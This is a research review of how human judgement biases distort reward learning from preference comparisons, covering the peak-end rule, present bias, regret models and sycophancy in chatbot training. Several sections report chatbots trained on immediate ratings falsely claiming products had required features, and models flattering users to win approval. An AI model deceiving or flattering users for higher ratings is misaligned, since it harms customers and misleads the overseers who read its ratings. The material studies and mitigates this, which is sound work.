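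Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long trial a mistake. They doubt that the same students would have kept a hand in the water if someone had offered them a dry towel after 60 seconds. If they are right, a student's demonstration would contradict that student's comparison, and the demonstration would be the better guide.

Most of the students remembered which trial was longer. Only six thought the long trial was the shorter one, and nine reported no difference. But their choices correlated at only 0.16 with their judgements of duration, compared with 0.80 for their judgements of overall discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people can use duration but tend not to attend to it. Showing the length of each experience next to the choice might therefore help people take it into account.

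### What the extremal formula leaves out

In the simplest form of the peak-end rule, people judge an experience by the average of its most intense moment and its last one. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people read another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes during an ordeal such as loud drilling, and judged how bad the whole episode was. Peak and final discomfort explained 94% of the variation in their judgements, and adding duration explained only 3% more. The readers judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only adds five minutes of discomfort.

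Chan and colleagues wrote the extremal formula with duration neglect in mind. When α = 1, the formula values an experience by its highest single reward, which comes at the most intense moment of a pleasant experience and the mildest moment of a painful one. The table applies three rules to the two series, with discomfort counted as negative reward.

| Rule | Value of 2, 5, 8 | Value of 2, 5, 8, 4 | Less unpleasant series |
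|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −15 | −19 | First |
| Average of peak and end | −8 | −6 | Second |
| Highest single reward | −2 | −2 | Neither |

Only the peak-end rule matches what people said. The extremal formula would give the same answer if the worst rating were 80 instead of 8.

The problem is worse when a simulated person uses the formula to plan. With α = 1, values start at zero and can never become negative. A person who plans this way is indifferent among all paths that contain only pain, however long or severe. The simulations with extremal bias therefore model people who chase high points, but not people who dread a terrible moment.

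Leaving the ending out of a model of how people judge causes a different error. Suppose clip A has three steps worth 4 each and then one worth 0, and clip B has three steps worth 0 and then one worth 4. The totals are 12 and 4, but the peak-end rule values A at 2 and B at 4, so a person who follows it prefers B by 2. Suppose an observer knows this preference and the value of every step except the last one in B. If the observer assumes the person compares totals, they infer that the last step is worth 14. If they assume the extremal model, they infer 6. The extremal model is wrong about the person, but its estimate is much closer to the true value of 4. Both assumptions lead the observer to overrate the event at the end, whereas overlooking myopia leads an observer to underrate late events.

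A human model that included the ending and the worst moment would be more realistic but harder to plan with, because the value of the next step would depend on the most intense moment so far and on whether the episode was about to end. The peak-end rule also doesn't define the peak of an experience with both a very good moment and a very bad one. Kahneman and colleagues thought their rule was incomplete, mentioning evidence that people respond to how quickly things improve or deteriorate, and suspecting that the first moments sometimes dominate.

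### Sweets, toys and DVDs

Most of this evidence concerns unpleasant experiences, while the simulated peak-seekers pursue pleasant ones. In 2008, Do, Rupert and Wolford reported a similar effect for gifts. Children who received a chocolate bar and then a piece of bubblegum on Halloween were less satisfied than those who received only the chocolate bar. Students who received an excellent DVD and then an average one were less satisfied than those who received only the excellent one. In NHPR's *Why Are Kids Who Get Less Candy Happier On Halloween?* (2013), Wolford explains that people judge "the trajectory", which declines when the lesser treat comes second.

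The candy result is doubtful. *No peak-end rule for simple positive experiences observed in children and adults* (Mah and Bernstein, 2019) describes three experiments, with 988 people in total, and the effect did not appear in any of them. In the first, 560 people received a chocolate bar, a lollipop or both, and rated how they felt on a seven-point scale. Mah and Bernstein also calculated that the original candy experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. It reported a very large one, 1.35 standard deviations, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate its size.

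| Gift | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Chocolate bar | 5.72 |
| Lollipop | 4.53 |
| Chocolate bar, then lollipop | 5.76 |
| Lollipop, then chocolate bar | 5.59 |

If people had averaged the peak and the end, the third rating would have been about 5.1. Mah and Bernstein calculated that the data favoured no effect over a peak-end effect by 12 to 1. In their third experiment, children aged 8 to 15 did rate a good toy followed by a dull one lower (5.50) than the good toy alone (6.04). The groups had only 22 and 23 children, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Across all three experiments combined, the evidence favoured no effect by about 8 to 1.

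A second sweet did not make people happier, so these ratings don't show that people add up the value of gifts either. The pattern is closest to the extremal formula, which would value each pair by its better item. But each person rated only one gift, and averages close to six on a seven-point scale left little room for a lollipop to raise them. Receiving a sweet also takes only a moment, so the experiment was a weak test of whether people neglect duration.

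The broader evidence for the peak-end rule is much stronger. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from studies in which people looked back on an experience. The peak-end score had a correlation of 0.58 with people's overall judgement (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), so it accounts for about a third of the variation in those judgements. Duration had essentially no effect.

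Alaybek and colleagues also found that the average of all the moments predicted people's judgements about as well as the peak and end did. Which of these people use matters for reward inference, because judging by the average causes fewer errors than judging by the peak. If two clips are equally long, the one with the higher average also has the higher total, so an observer who wrongly assumes that people judge by totals will still rank the clips correctly. The usual methods compare clips of equal length, so they avoid errors from averaging but not from judging by the peak. The correlations can't show which rule people use, because experiences with better peaks usually have better averages too. Experiments that separate the two, such as the cold-water experiment, are more informative.

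It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to people who watch clips of a robot. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) summarises two conditions that weaken the peak-end rule, delay and low intensity. Peaks and endings predict people's judgements less well after somewhere between three and seven weeks, but people who compare clips answer within seconds, so delay shouldn't weaken the rule here. Low intensity might. When people in three countries looked back on an ordinary day, the best predictor of their judgement was the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, and they largely ignored the ending. Watching a robot walk is more like an ordinary day than like holding a hand in cold water, so the rule may predict judgements of clips less well.

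People can neglect the duration of pain even when they are only watching someone else feel it. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study of colonoscopies lasting from 4 to 69 minutes, in which duration had no significant effect on how patients later rated their discomfort. The doctors and nurses who had watched also based their judgements on the worst and final moments. They were in a similar position to someone who rates a machine's behaviour from the outside.

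### How short-sighted people are

Economists often measure short-sightedness with a present-bias factor, b, which multiplies the value of everything after today and equals 1 for a person without the bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies that estimate b alongside ordinary discounting.

| Type of reward | Average b | 95% confidence interval |
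|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.938 | 0.905 to 0.972 |
| Other rewards | 0.750 | 0.643 to 0.857 |

The figure for money is corrected for selective reporting, the tendency of researchers to publish striking results. Cheung and colleagues found no sign of selective reporting for other rewards. Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, and stronger still for rewards that people consume. One likely reason is that people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. The second row is therefore more relevant to machines that help with food, exercise or chores.

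This bias is much milder than the one in the running example, where a person with γ = 0.7 chooses between 4 now and 10 in five steps. That person gives the late reward only 17% of its value. A person with b = 0.75 and an ordinary discount factor of 0.95 gives it 0.75 × 0.95⁵, or 58%. The late reward is worth 5.8 to this second person, who waits 86% of the time if β = 1. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 and no present bias infers a late reward of 7.5 instead of 10, and the machine correctly waits.

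The machine makes the wrong choice only if the late reward is truly worth between 5.2 and 6.9. For money, with b = 0.938, the upper limit is 5.5. So in a single choice of this kind, average present bias causes an error only when the options are close in value.

A mild bias can do much more harm when a choice is repeated. Suppose a chore takes 10 units of effort today, the effort grows by 10% with each day of delay, and there is no ordinary discounting. With b = 0.75, tomorrow's 11 units feel like 8.25, so a person who doesn't foresee their own procrastination puts the chore off. They do the same each day, and after ten days the chore takes 26 units. An observer who assumes no bias might conclude that the person doesn't mind the growing effort. With b = 0.938, tomorrow's chore feels like 10.3 units, so the person does it today.

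These figures are averages, and the confidence intervals show how precisely the studies estimate them, not how much people differ. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* (Keidel, Rramani and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that people differ considerably in how steeply they discount. Large studies link steeper discounting only weakly to impulsiveness and extraversion, so a personality questionnaire would be a poor way to estimate a particular person's discounting.

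Suppose half of a group has b = 1 and the other half has b = 0.5. An observer who assumes the average of 0.75 for everyone would infer a late reward of 13.3 from the first half and 6.7 from the second, although it is worth 10 to both. The correction makes the estimate worse for the people who had no bias. The observer would also mistake a difference in discounting for a difference in taste.

Circumstances also affect people's choices. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022) collected 13,629 responses from 61 countries and found that people in poorer countries typically had a stronger preference for immediate gains. This pattern did not appear for losses. Someone who needs money for this week's food has a good reason to take it now, so a machine that treated a strong preference for immediate gains as a bias would overrule sound judgements more often for poorer people than for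 richer people.

The timescale of these studies also limits what they can show about demonstrations. Economists usually offer rewards days, weeks or months apart, while a driver merging into traffic plans a few seconds ahead. People don't discount enough over three seconds to explain an avoidable collision, so when a demonstrator overlooks something a few seconds away, the cause is more likely a limit on planning or attention. A discount factor estimated from choices about money would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring how far ahead a driver looks.

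### Judging where a clip leads

The standard model of comparisons assumes that people add up the rewards inside each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes the regret preference model, in which people compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end))

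V is the value of a state, as in the Bellman update. V(start) is what the person could have achieved from the beginning of the clip, and the part in brackets is what they can still achieve after it. If nobody made a mistake during the clip, the two are equal and the regret is zero.

The paper illustrates this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts safe and speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the second, the car starts in danger and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a scrape and 100 for a crash, and a scrape was the best possible outcome in the second clip.

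| Clip | V(start) | Reward in the clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A person who adds up rewards prefers the first clip by 5, since nothing bad has happened yet. A person who compares regret prefers the second clip by 100, and most people would probably agree. Judging by regret is nearly the opposite of myopia, because the person counts rewards that come after the clip has ended.

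To test the two models, the researchers recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for most steps. The instructions expressed these rewards in dollars, and people practised driving the van before they each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

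They measured how well each model predicted unseen comparisons. A model that always gave each clip a 50% chance of being preferred had a loss of 0.69, where lower is better. The model based on total reward scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The regret model's improvement over guessing was about 70% larger than the total-reward model's, although neither predicted people's choices very accurately. A loss of zero was impossible because people could answer that two clips were equally good, and no model can score below 0.69 on those answers.

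A second test looked at pairs of clips whose total rewards differed by exactly 1 or exactly 2. With that difference held constant, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. They were therefore considering where the clips led, which total reward doesn't fully capture.

The choice of model mattered most when data was scarce. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model was usually slightly better. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often. The test favored the model based on totals, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. Without that batch, the model based on totals led to driving worse than moving at random.

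One reason for such failures is that comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to every reward. If the van gets a reward of −1 at each step, it does best by reaching its destination quickly. Adding 2 to every reward doesn't change how the clips' totals compare, but the van now gets 1 at each step and does best by driving around forever. Under the regret model, the same change would alter which clips look like mistakes, so people's choices would reveal it.

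The paper proves more generally that if people follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons of all possible clips determine which policies are best, even if the observer doesn't know γ. Comparisons based on totals don't guarantee this. For example, suppose a safe action gives 0, and a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worthwhile if the prize is above 10. People who compare totals without error rank the prize first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. People who compare regret judge the decision rather than its outcome. If the prize is 11, they prefer even a losing gamble to the safe action, and if it is 9, they prefer the safe action even to a winning gamble.

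The proof assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. The researchers made the best route hard to work out from most squares, so people must sometimes have been wrong about it, yet the regret model still did well. But these people had just learned the rules and rewards of a small grid. Someone judging a robot surgeon or a chess program may not know which moves were mistakes.

### When foresight looks like reward

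If people compare regret and the learner assumes totals, the learner can fit their choices perfectly and still infer the wrong reward function. The reason lies in the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the value of the best action available:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The best action has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages, so the regret model is the usual logistic formula with advantages in place of rewards.

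A learner that assumes people judge by total reward will therefore infer advantages and treat them as rewards. If arriving gives a reward of 50 and every other step gives −1, a van d steps from its destination is in a state with a value of 51 − d.

| Step | True reward | Reward that the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −1 | 0 |
| Into a wall, without moving | −1 | −1 |
| Away from the destination | −1 | −2 |
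| Arriving | 50 | 0 |

The inferred rewards are very different from the true ones, and arriving at the destination earns no more than any other step on the best route. They still lead to the right behaviour on this map, because every mistake gets a negative reward while steps on the best route get zero. When actions have predictable results, the advantage is the true reward plus potential shaping, with V as the potential. The inferred rewards also make planning unnecessary, because the people who compared the clips had already taken the future into account. A machine that looks only one step ahead would drive straight to the destination.

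One problem is that the learner's reward estimates can all be off by the same unknown constant. Suppose they are all too high by 1.5. A van six steps from its destination then collects a total reward of 9 by driving there, but it can collect 0.5 per step indefinitely by pushing against a wall. A machine that plans far ahead will therefore never arrive, although one that looks only one step ahead still will. An error of less than 1 would do no harm here, because wasted steps would still have negative rewards.

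Clips that continue after the van has arrived can determine the constant. Suppose one clip shows the van arriving on its first step and then standing still for two more, while another shows three good steps on the way. The learner sets the reward after arrival to zero. Neither clip contains a mistake, so people who compare regret choose each half the time. If every other inferred reward were too high by 1.5, the clips would total 1.5 and 4.5, and the learner would wrongly predict a strong preference for the second. The totals are equal only if the constant is zero.

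The second problem arises when the environment changes. If the customer moves to a new address, a machine given the true rewards can move the payment of 50 and plan a new route, but the inferred rewards still penalise every step away from the old address. A learner that assumes the regret model from the start would avoid this problem, but it has to estimate V for each reward function it considers. The researchers made this practical by calculating in advance where a set of different policies would lead, then using the best of them to approximate V.

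Developers could also change how people judge instead of changing the model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that people can judge either the quality of decisions or the desirability of outcomes, and that training or interface design could influence which they do. For example, a developer whose learner assumes that people compare clips by total reward could display each clip's total and ask people to ignore what happens after the clip ends. Someone has to be able to calculate that total, so the training would have to use tasks with known rewards and carry over to tasks without them.

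### Judging by a mistaken map

To judge where a clip leads, people have to predict what would happen next, and they may be wrong. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people. They taught participants how movement worked in a grid world, then used written instructions to change their beliefs about it. Because they assigned the instructions at random, differences in taste could not explain systematic differences in the feedback.

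Shaheen and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They found that the instructions influenced feedback through people's beliefs about how the world worked. This was true for three kinds of feedback (comparing two paths, correcting a path and switching the machine off) and also when they changed how the grid world looked.

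The most surprising result is that mistaken beliefs about the odds can affect how people compare finished clips. If people consider where each clip leads as well as the rewards they see, a false belief can change V(end) and therefore their choice. Ghosal and colleagues had argued that such beliefs shouldn't affect these comparisons because nothing is left to predict, which is correct if people only add up the rewards they see.

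Suppose a van is five steps from its destination by way of a bridge, and the rewards are the same as before. In clip A, the van moves two steps towards the bridge and ends three steps from the destination. In clip B, it moves two steps the other way and ends seven steps from the destination by road. The rewards within the clips are equal, but clip A ends in a state worth 48 and clip B in one worth 44. A person who wrongly believes the bridge is closed thinks the van in clip A must turn back and travel 11 steps, so they value its position at only 40. With β = 1, this person chooses B 98% of the time.

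An observer who assumes the regret model and that the person's beliefs are accurate must explain why the person avoids a good route. If the only unknown is the reward for crossing the bridge, the observer infers a penalty of at least 8. A machine with this reward function has no reason to prefer the bridge, and if the penalty is above 8, it will take the long road even though the bridge is open. The person avoided the bridge only because they didn't know it was open. Demonstrations can mislead in the same way, as when the ten Lunar Lander players failed to allow for gravity and crashed.

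One remedy is to ask people what they expect to happen, or to correct their beliefs before asking for feedback. Another is to show complete episodes. If two clips start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance, the regret model and the model based on totals make identical predictions. People then don't have to imagine what happens after the clip, so this source of error disappears.

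To judge a short clip, people need a correct idea of what comes next. Complete episodes avoid this problem, but they are longer, so people have more chance to neglect how long each part lasted, as most of the students in the cold-water experiment did. Step counts like those in Ghosal and colleagues' seven-person study help people take duration into account, and they are easy to provide on a coloured grid. On a task where nobody yet knows which features matter, a developer would first have to decide what to count.

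## Biased ratings in the training of language models

The value of advice depends on what happens after someone follows it, but people who rate chatbot replies usually see only the conversation. They have to predict the rest, much as people judging a clip of a delivery van have to predict what happens after the clip ends. Rating a chatbot is harder because the reply itself can change what they predict.

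### Advice about televisions

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers in three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In the shop, a customer needs a product with a particular feature and can buy one of three options or nothing. The chatbot has a table of each option's price and eight features. The customer can't see the features, so they rely on what the chatbot tells them.

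The researchers measured how well each customer did with a score they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the customer buys a product without the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

In one example, the customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Two of the three have it, at $1,438 and $1,860, and the table doesn't give the resolution of the third, which costs $1,010. Buying the $1,438 television scores 1 and the $1,860 one scores 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the $1,010 television was the cheapest with 8K, and the customer bought it. If that television lacks 8K, the score is −1, but the customer finds out only after rating the chatbot.

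For each setting, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons in which a customer talked to the chatbots of two shops and chose the better service. In the usual method, the customer compares the shops right after the conversations. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer first decides what to buy, learns whether the product has the required feature, and only then compares the shops. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes.

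The table shows the results for one chatbot, Llama-2-7B, in the shop. PPO trains the chatbot against a separate reward model, while DPO adjusts it directly to fit the comparisons. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When customers compared the shops | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
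| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought a product without the feature they needed. They still gave the chatbot almost the highest possible rating. During training on immediate comparisons, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern for restaurants and courses.

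### Why hindsight reverses the lesson

Suppose a customer values a suitable television at 1 and an unsuitable one at −1, and no television in either shop is suitable. The first chatbot says so, and the customer leaves without buying anything, for a value of 0. The second falsely claims that one of them is suitable, so the customer buys it and expects a value of 1. With β = 1, the customer prefers the second chatbot 73% of the time. After learning the truth, they compare 0 with −1 and prefer the first chatbot 73% of the time. A learner infers a reward for the false claim, relative to the honest answer, of +1 from the customer's earlier preferences and −1 from the later ones.

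The customer gives the television's resolution its full weight but has a false belief about it, so correcting the discount factor γ wouldn't help. The effect on the data is still the same as if the customer had stopped planning before the television arrived, because the real outcome can't affect the rating.

A chatbot can earn a high immediate rating either by improving the outcome or by making the customer too optimistic about it. Simulating the outcome removes the second option, since the simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. This should hold even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate. To test this, Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes with the chatbot's own, much smaller model. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

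The simulation has to run long enough to include the important consequences. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N steps of what follows, the difference in value that they perceive between two options is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 13.6 after 20 steps and 0.22 after 100. In the shop, one step is enough because nothing important happens after the customer learns whether the product is suitable. Career advice would need a much longer simulation, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too simple for consequences that unfold in several stages.

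Hindsight about one purchase also doesn't show what the customer missed. In another example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and was satisfied, because they never learned that the cheaper one had them too. The purchase scored 0.81, so the harm was small, but a rating made after the outcome still can't penalise the omission. When Liang and colleagues gave customers the facts about all three options, the customers could also compare their purchase with the alternatives.

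### What human shoppers thought

Liang and colleagues tested the chatbots with 200 participants in ten shopping tasks. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate comparisons and half used one trained with hindsight, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and again afterwards. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

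| Measure | Trained on immediate comparisons | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Developers could miss the problem if they compared the two chatbots by immediate ratings. The difference in the first row, 0.05, is only about a third of its standard error, so it gives no reason to prefer either chatbot. Only the second chatbot's ratings had a detectable correlation with true utility.

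This is good evidence that the training changed the chatbots in a way that matters to people, but weaker evidence about human raters, because a language model made all the training comparisons. As a check, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model in all ten. With so few scenarios, though, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 70%. The shop also makes deception unusually easy, since customers can't look up the product's features anywhere else.

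### Flattery in a controlled experiment

GPT-4o flattered its users after an update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Chatbots may do this for several reasons, and an experiment can isolate one possible reason. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people rate flattering replies higher, using 2,405 participants. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement with users or praise of them.

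In two of the three experiments, people imagined being in a dispute adapted from an online forum, where members had judged that the person asking for advice was in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved of that person's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows the effect of the approving version, in points on seven-point scales.

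| Measure | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the approving source more and were more willing to return to it. In the second experiment, half the participants believed a human had written the reply. They rated it higher, but approval affected their judgement about as much as it affected that of participants who thought an AI had written it. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

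Each person rated only one reply, so the study doesn't directly show how often people would choose the approving reply over the disapproving one. The margin of error for the third experiment suggests that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random rating of the approving chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. If people chose the approving reply in that share of comparisons, a reward model trained on them with β = 1 would score approving replies about 0.36 higher.

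The evidence that approval raises ratings is strong, because Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random and found the effect in all three experiments. The evidence that approval left people worse off is less direct. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had already judged the person to be at fault, so greater certainty of being right was probably a mistake. In the real conflicts, nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured participants' intentions but did not follow up on the relationships. They also included no neutral reply, so the results can't show whether participants liked approval or disliked criticism, though either would bias ratings in the same direction.

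Short-sightedness could explain the result if people enjoy the approval now and give too little weight to the damage later. But they also became more convinced that they were right, and often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "honest". To that extent they resemble the customer who believes the television has 8K resolution, because the reply has persuaded them that there will be no damage.

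### How a small tilt becomes a reward

Even a much smaller bias in ratings than this affects training. In the illustrative example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strain among some raters raises the share who prefer a reply from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. A rise from 90% to 93% adds more, 0.39, because on the logistic curve it takes a larger change in reward to raise a probability that is already high.

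The final stage of training can magnify this gap. If λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the model's starting point, the ideal result is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

Suppose the model at first gives two replies equally often, and the tilt adds 0.12 to the reward for one of them.

| Penalty strength λ | Change in the odds of the favoured reply | New probability of the favoured reply |
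|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | × 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | × 11 | 92% |

With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the model gives the favoured reply exactly as often as raters prefer it. With a weaker penalty, a very slight preference in the ratings produces a model that nearly always gives that reply. These results assume ideal optimisation, and real training may not reach them.

Such a tilt can also be hard to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who each give one label and work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. If labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they are only as informative as 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48, independent labels. A tilt of three points is then less than half a standard error, whereas it would be nearly two if all the labels were independent. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't expose the tilt either, because raters under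 the same strain would tend to err in the same direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to test whether strain has this effect. They predict that strained raters will favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that are slow to suggest a different course. This preference should grow as raters see more distressing material, and models trained on their ratings should show it mainly on prompts about distress or loneliness. If ratings stay stable once an auditor controls for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis becomes less likely.

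Only the companies and their contractors have the records needed to test the link with exposure. Outsiders can test the prediction about models' replies, but a company might also have made its model warm on purpose. Most of the evidence that this work causes strain comes from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot replies.

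### When optimisation amplifies the tilt

In the two-reply example, the favoured reply always becomes more common. A real model can give many different replies, and their rewards vary for other reasons. Shapira and colleagues work out when optimisation increases the share of replies that have some unwanted property, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. They divide the replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward / λ) among the agreeing replies, m₀ the average among the correcting ones, and p the share that agreed before optimisation. Then

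change in the share that agrees = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(reward / λ) over all replies. The share rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If the model never agreed with the false belief to begin with, p is zero and the share stays at zero, because optimisation only changes the frequency of replies that the model could already give.

When optimisation is weak, the condition is that agreeing replies have a higher average reward. When it is strong, a few replies with very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose every correcting reply has a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and the other 5% have a reward of 5. Agreeing replies then have an average reward of 0.25. If half the replies agreed at the start, the share of agreeing replies changes as follows.

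| Penalty strength λ | m₁ | m₀ | Share that agrees after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.22 | 47% |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 49% |
| 1 | 8.37 | 2.72 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1,102 | 7.39 | 99% |

A developer who optimised gently would see the model agree with false beliefs slightly less often and might conclude that optimising harder was safe.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the average reward back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry rule describes people's choices correctly, agreeing replies get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply, across all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting reply, are positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. Suppose raters compare one agreeing reply with ten corrections. They choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time against each of nine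 corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, an excellent correction. The agreeing reply wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are (9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10, or about −0.09, so the corrections get the higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with the models. The models favoured correcting replies on most questions, but agreeing replies had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of the questions.

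They then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. Choosing from more replies made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. Both changes were in the direction the theory predicted. A language model also agreed with mistakes more often after training with PPO than before.

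The theory suggests subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing reply when the user is wrong. The smallest amount that prevents optimisation from increasing agreement is λ · ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀. In the table's third row this is 1.12, which would bring the share back to 50%. The correction does not remove any agreement the model showed before optimisation. It also requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when the user only implies a belief or the reply endorses it only through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

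They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because they are more likely to share the mistake. If so, hiring independent raters would help. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approval raised ratings less when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's. But the participants who imagined a conflict were also answering from the user's point of view, and they read a single reply instead of having a conversation, so the comparison doesn't test the conjecture.

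### Giving suspect labels less weight

Shapira and colleagues correct the reward after a model has learned it. Horter and colleagues instead try to keep the bias out of the learned reward by lowering β for labels that a second language model judges to be biased. If there are three biased labels for every sound one, the sound label needs more than three times the β of each biased label to outweigh them.

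The judge need not be confident to produce that difference. On the larger of the two question sets, Horter and colleagues set θ to 0.40 and k to 30 in their formula for β, so β falls steeply as D, the judge's probability that the label reflects a bias, approaches 0.40. Suppose D is 0.52 for each biased label and 0.48 for the sound one. Each biased label then has a β of 0.027, and the sound one has a β of 0.083. The sound label has 3.1 times the weight of a biased one, just enough to outweigh all three and reverse the order. If the judge makes the opposite mistake by the same margin, each biased label has 3.1 times the weight of the sound one, and the three together have more than nine times its weight.

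The correction therefore works almost like a switch, which may explain why it helped greatly with biases the judge recognised and hardly at all with those it couldn't detect. This is also why the judge has to assess the chosen answer as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues based β only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, sound and biased labels on the same question both lost weight. Accuracy on the smaller question set was 9.4%, compared with 54.6% when β depended on the answer.

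The next table shows how accuracy on the larger set changed with the proportion of biased labels. Before this training, the model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels per sound label | Weight the sound label needs, relative to each biased one | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with a separate β for each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1 times | 47.9% | 82.7% |
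| 3 | More than 3 times | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | More than 5 times | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Even with five biased labels for every unbiased one, the corrected model did better than the untrained model. With a second language model, Qwen3-8B, the correction raised accuracy from 45.8% before training to 60.0%. Accuracy on unrelated factual questions fell by half a percentage point, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

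These results show that the weighting can work, but the conditions were favourable. Horter and colleagues created the biased labels themselves by marking the biased answer as preferred, so no human raters took part. Every question had two answers, one sound and one biased, and the model only had to choose between them. In real ratings, a reply may be partly right, and a rater may prefer it for both good and bad reasons.

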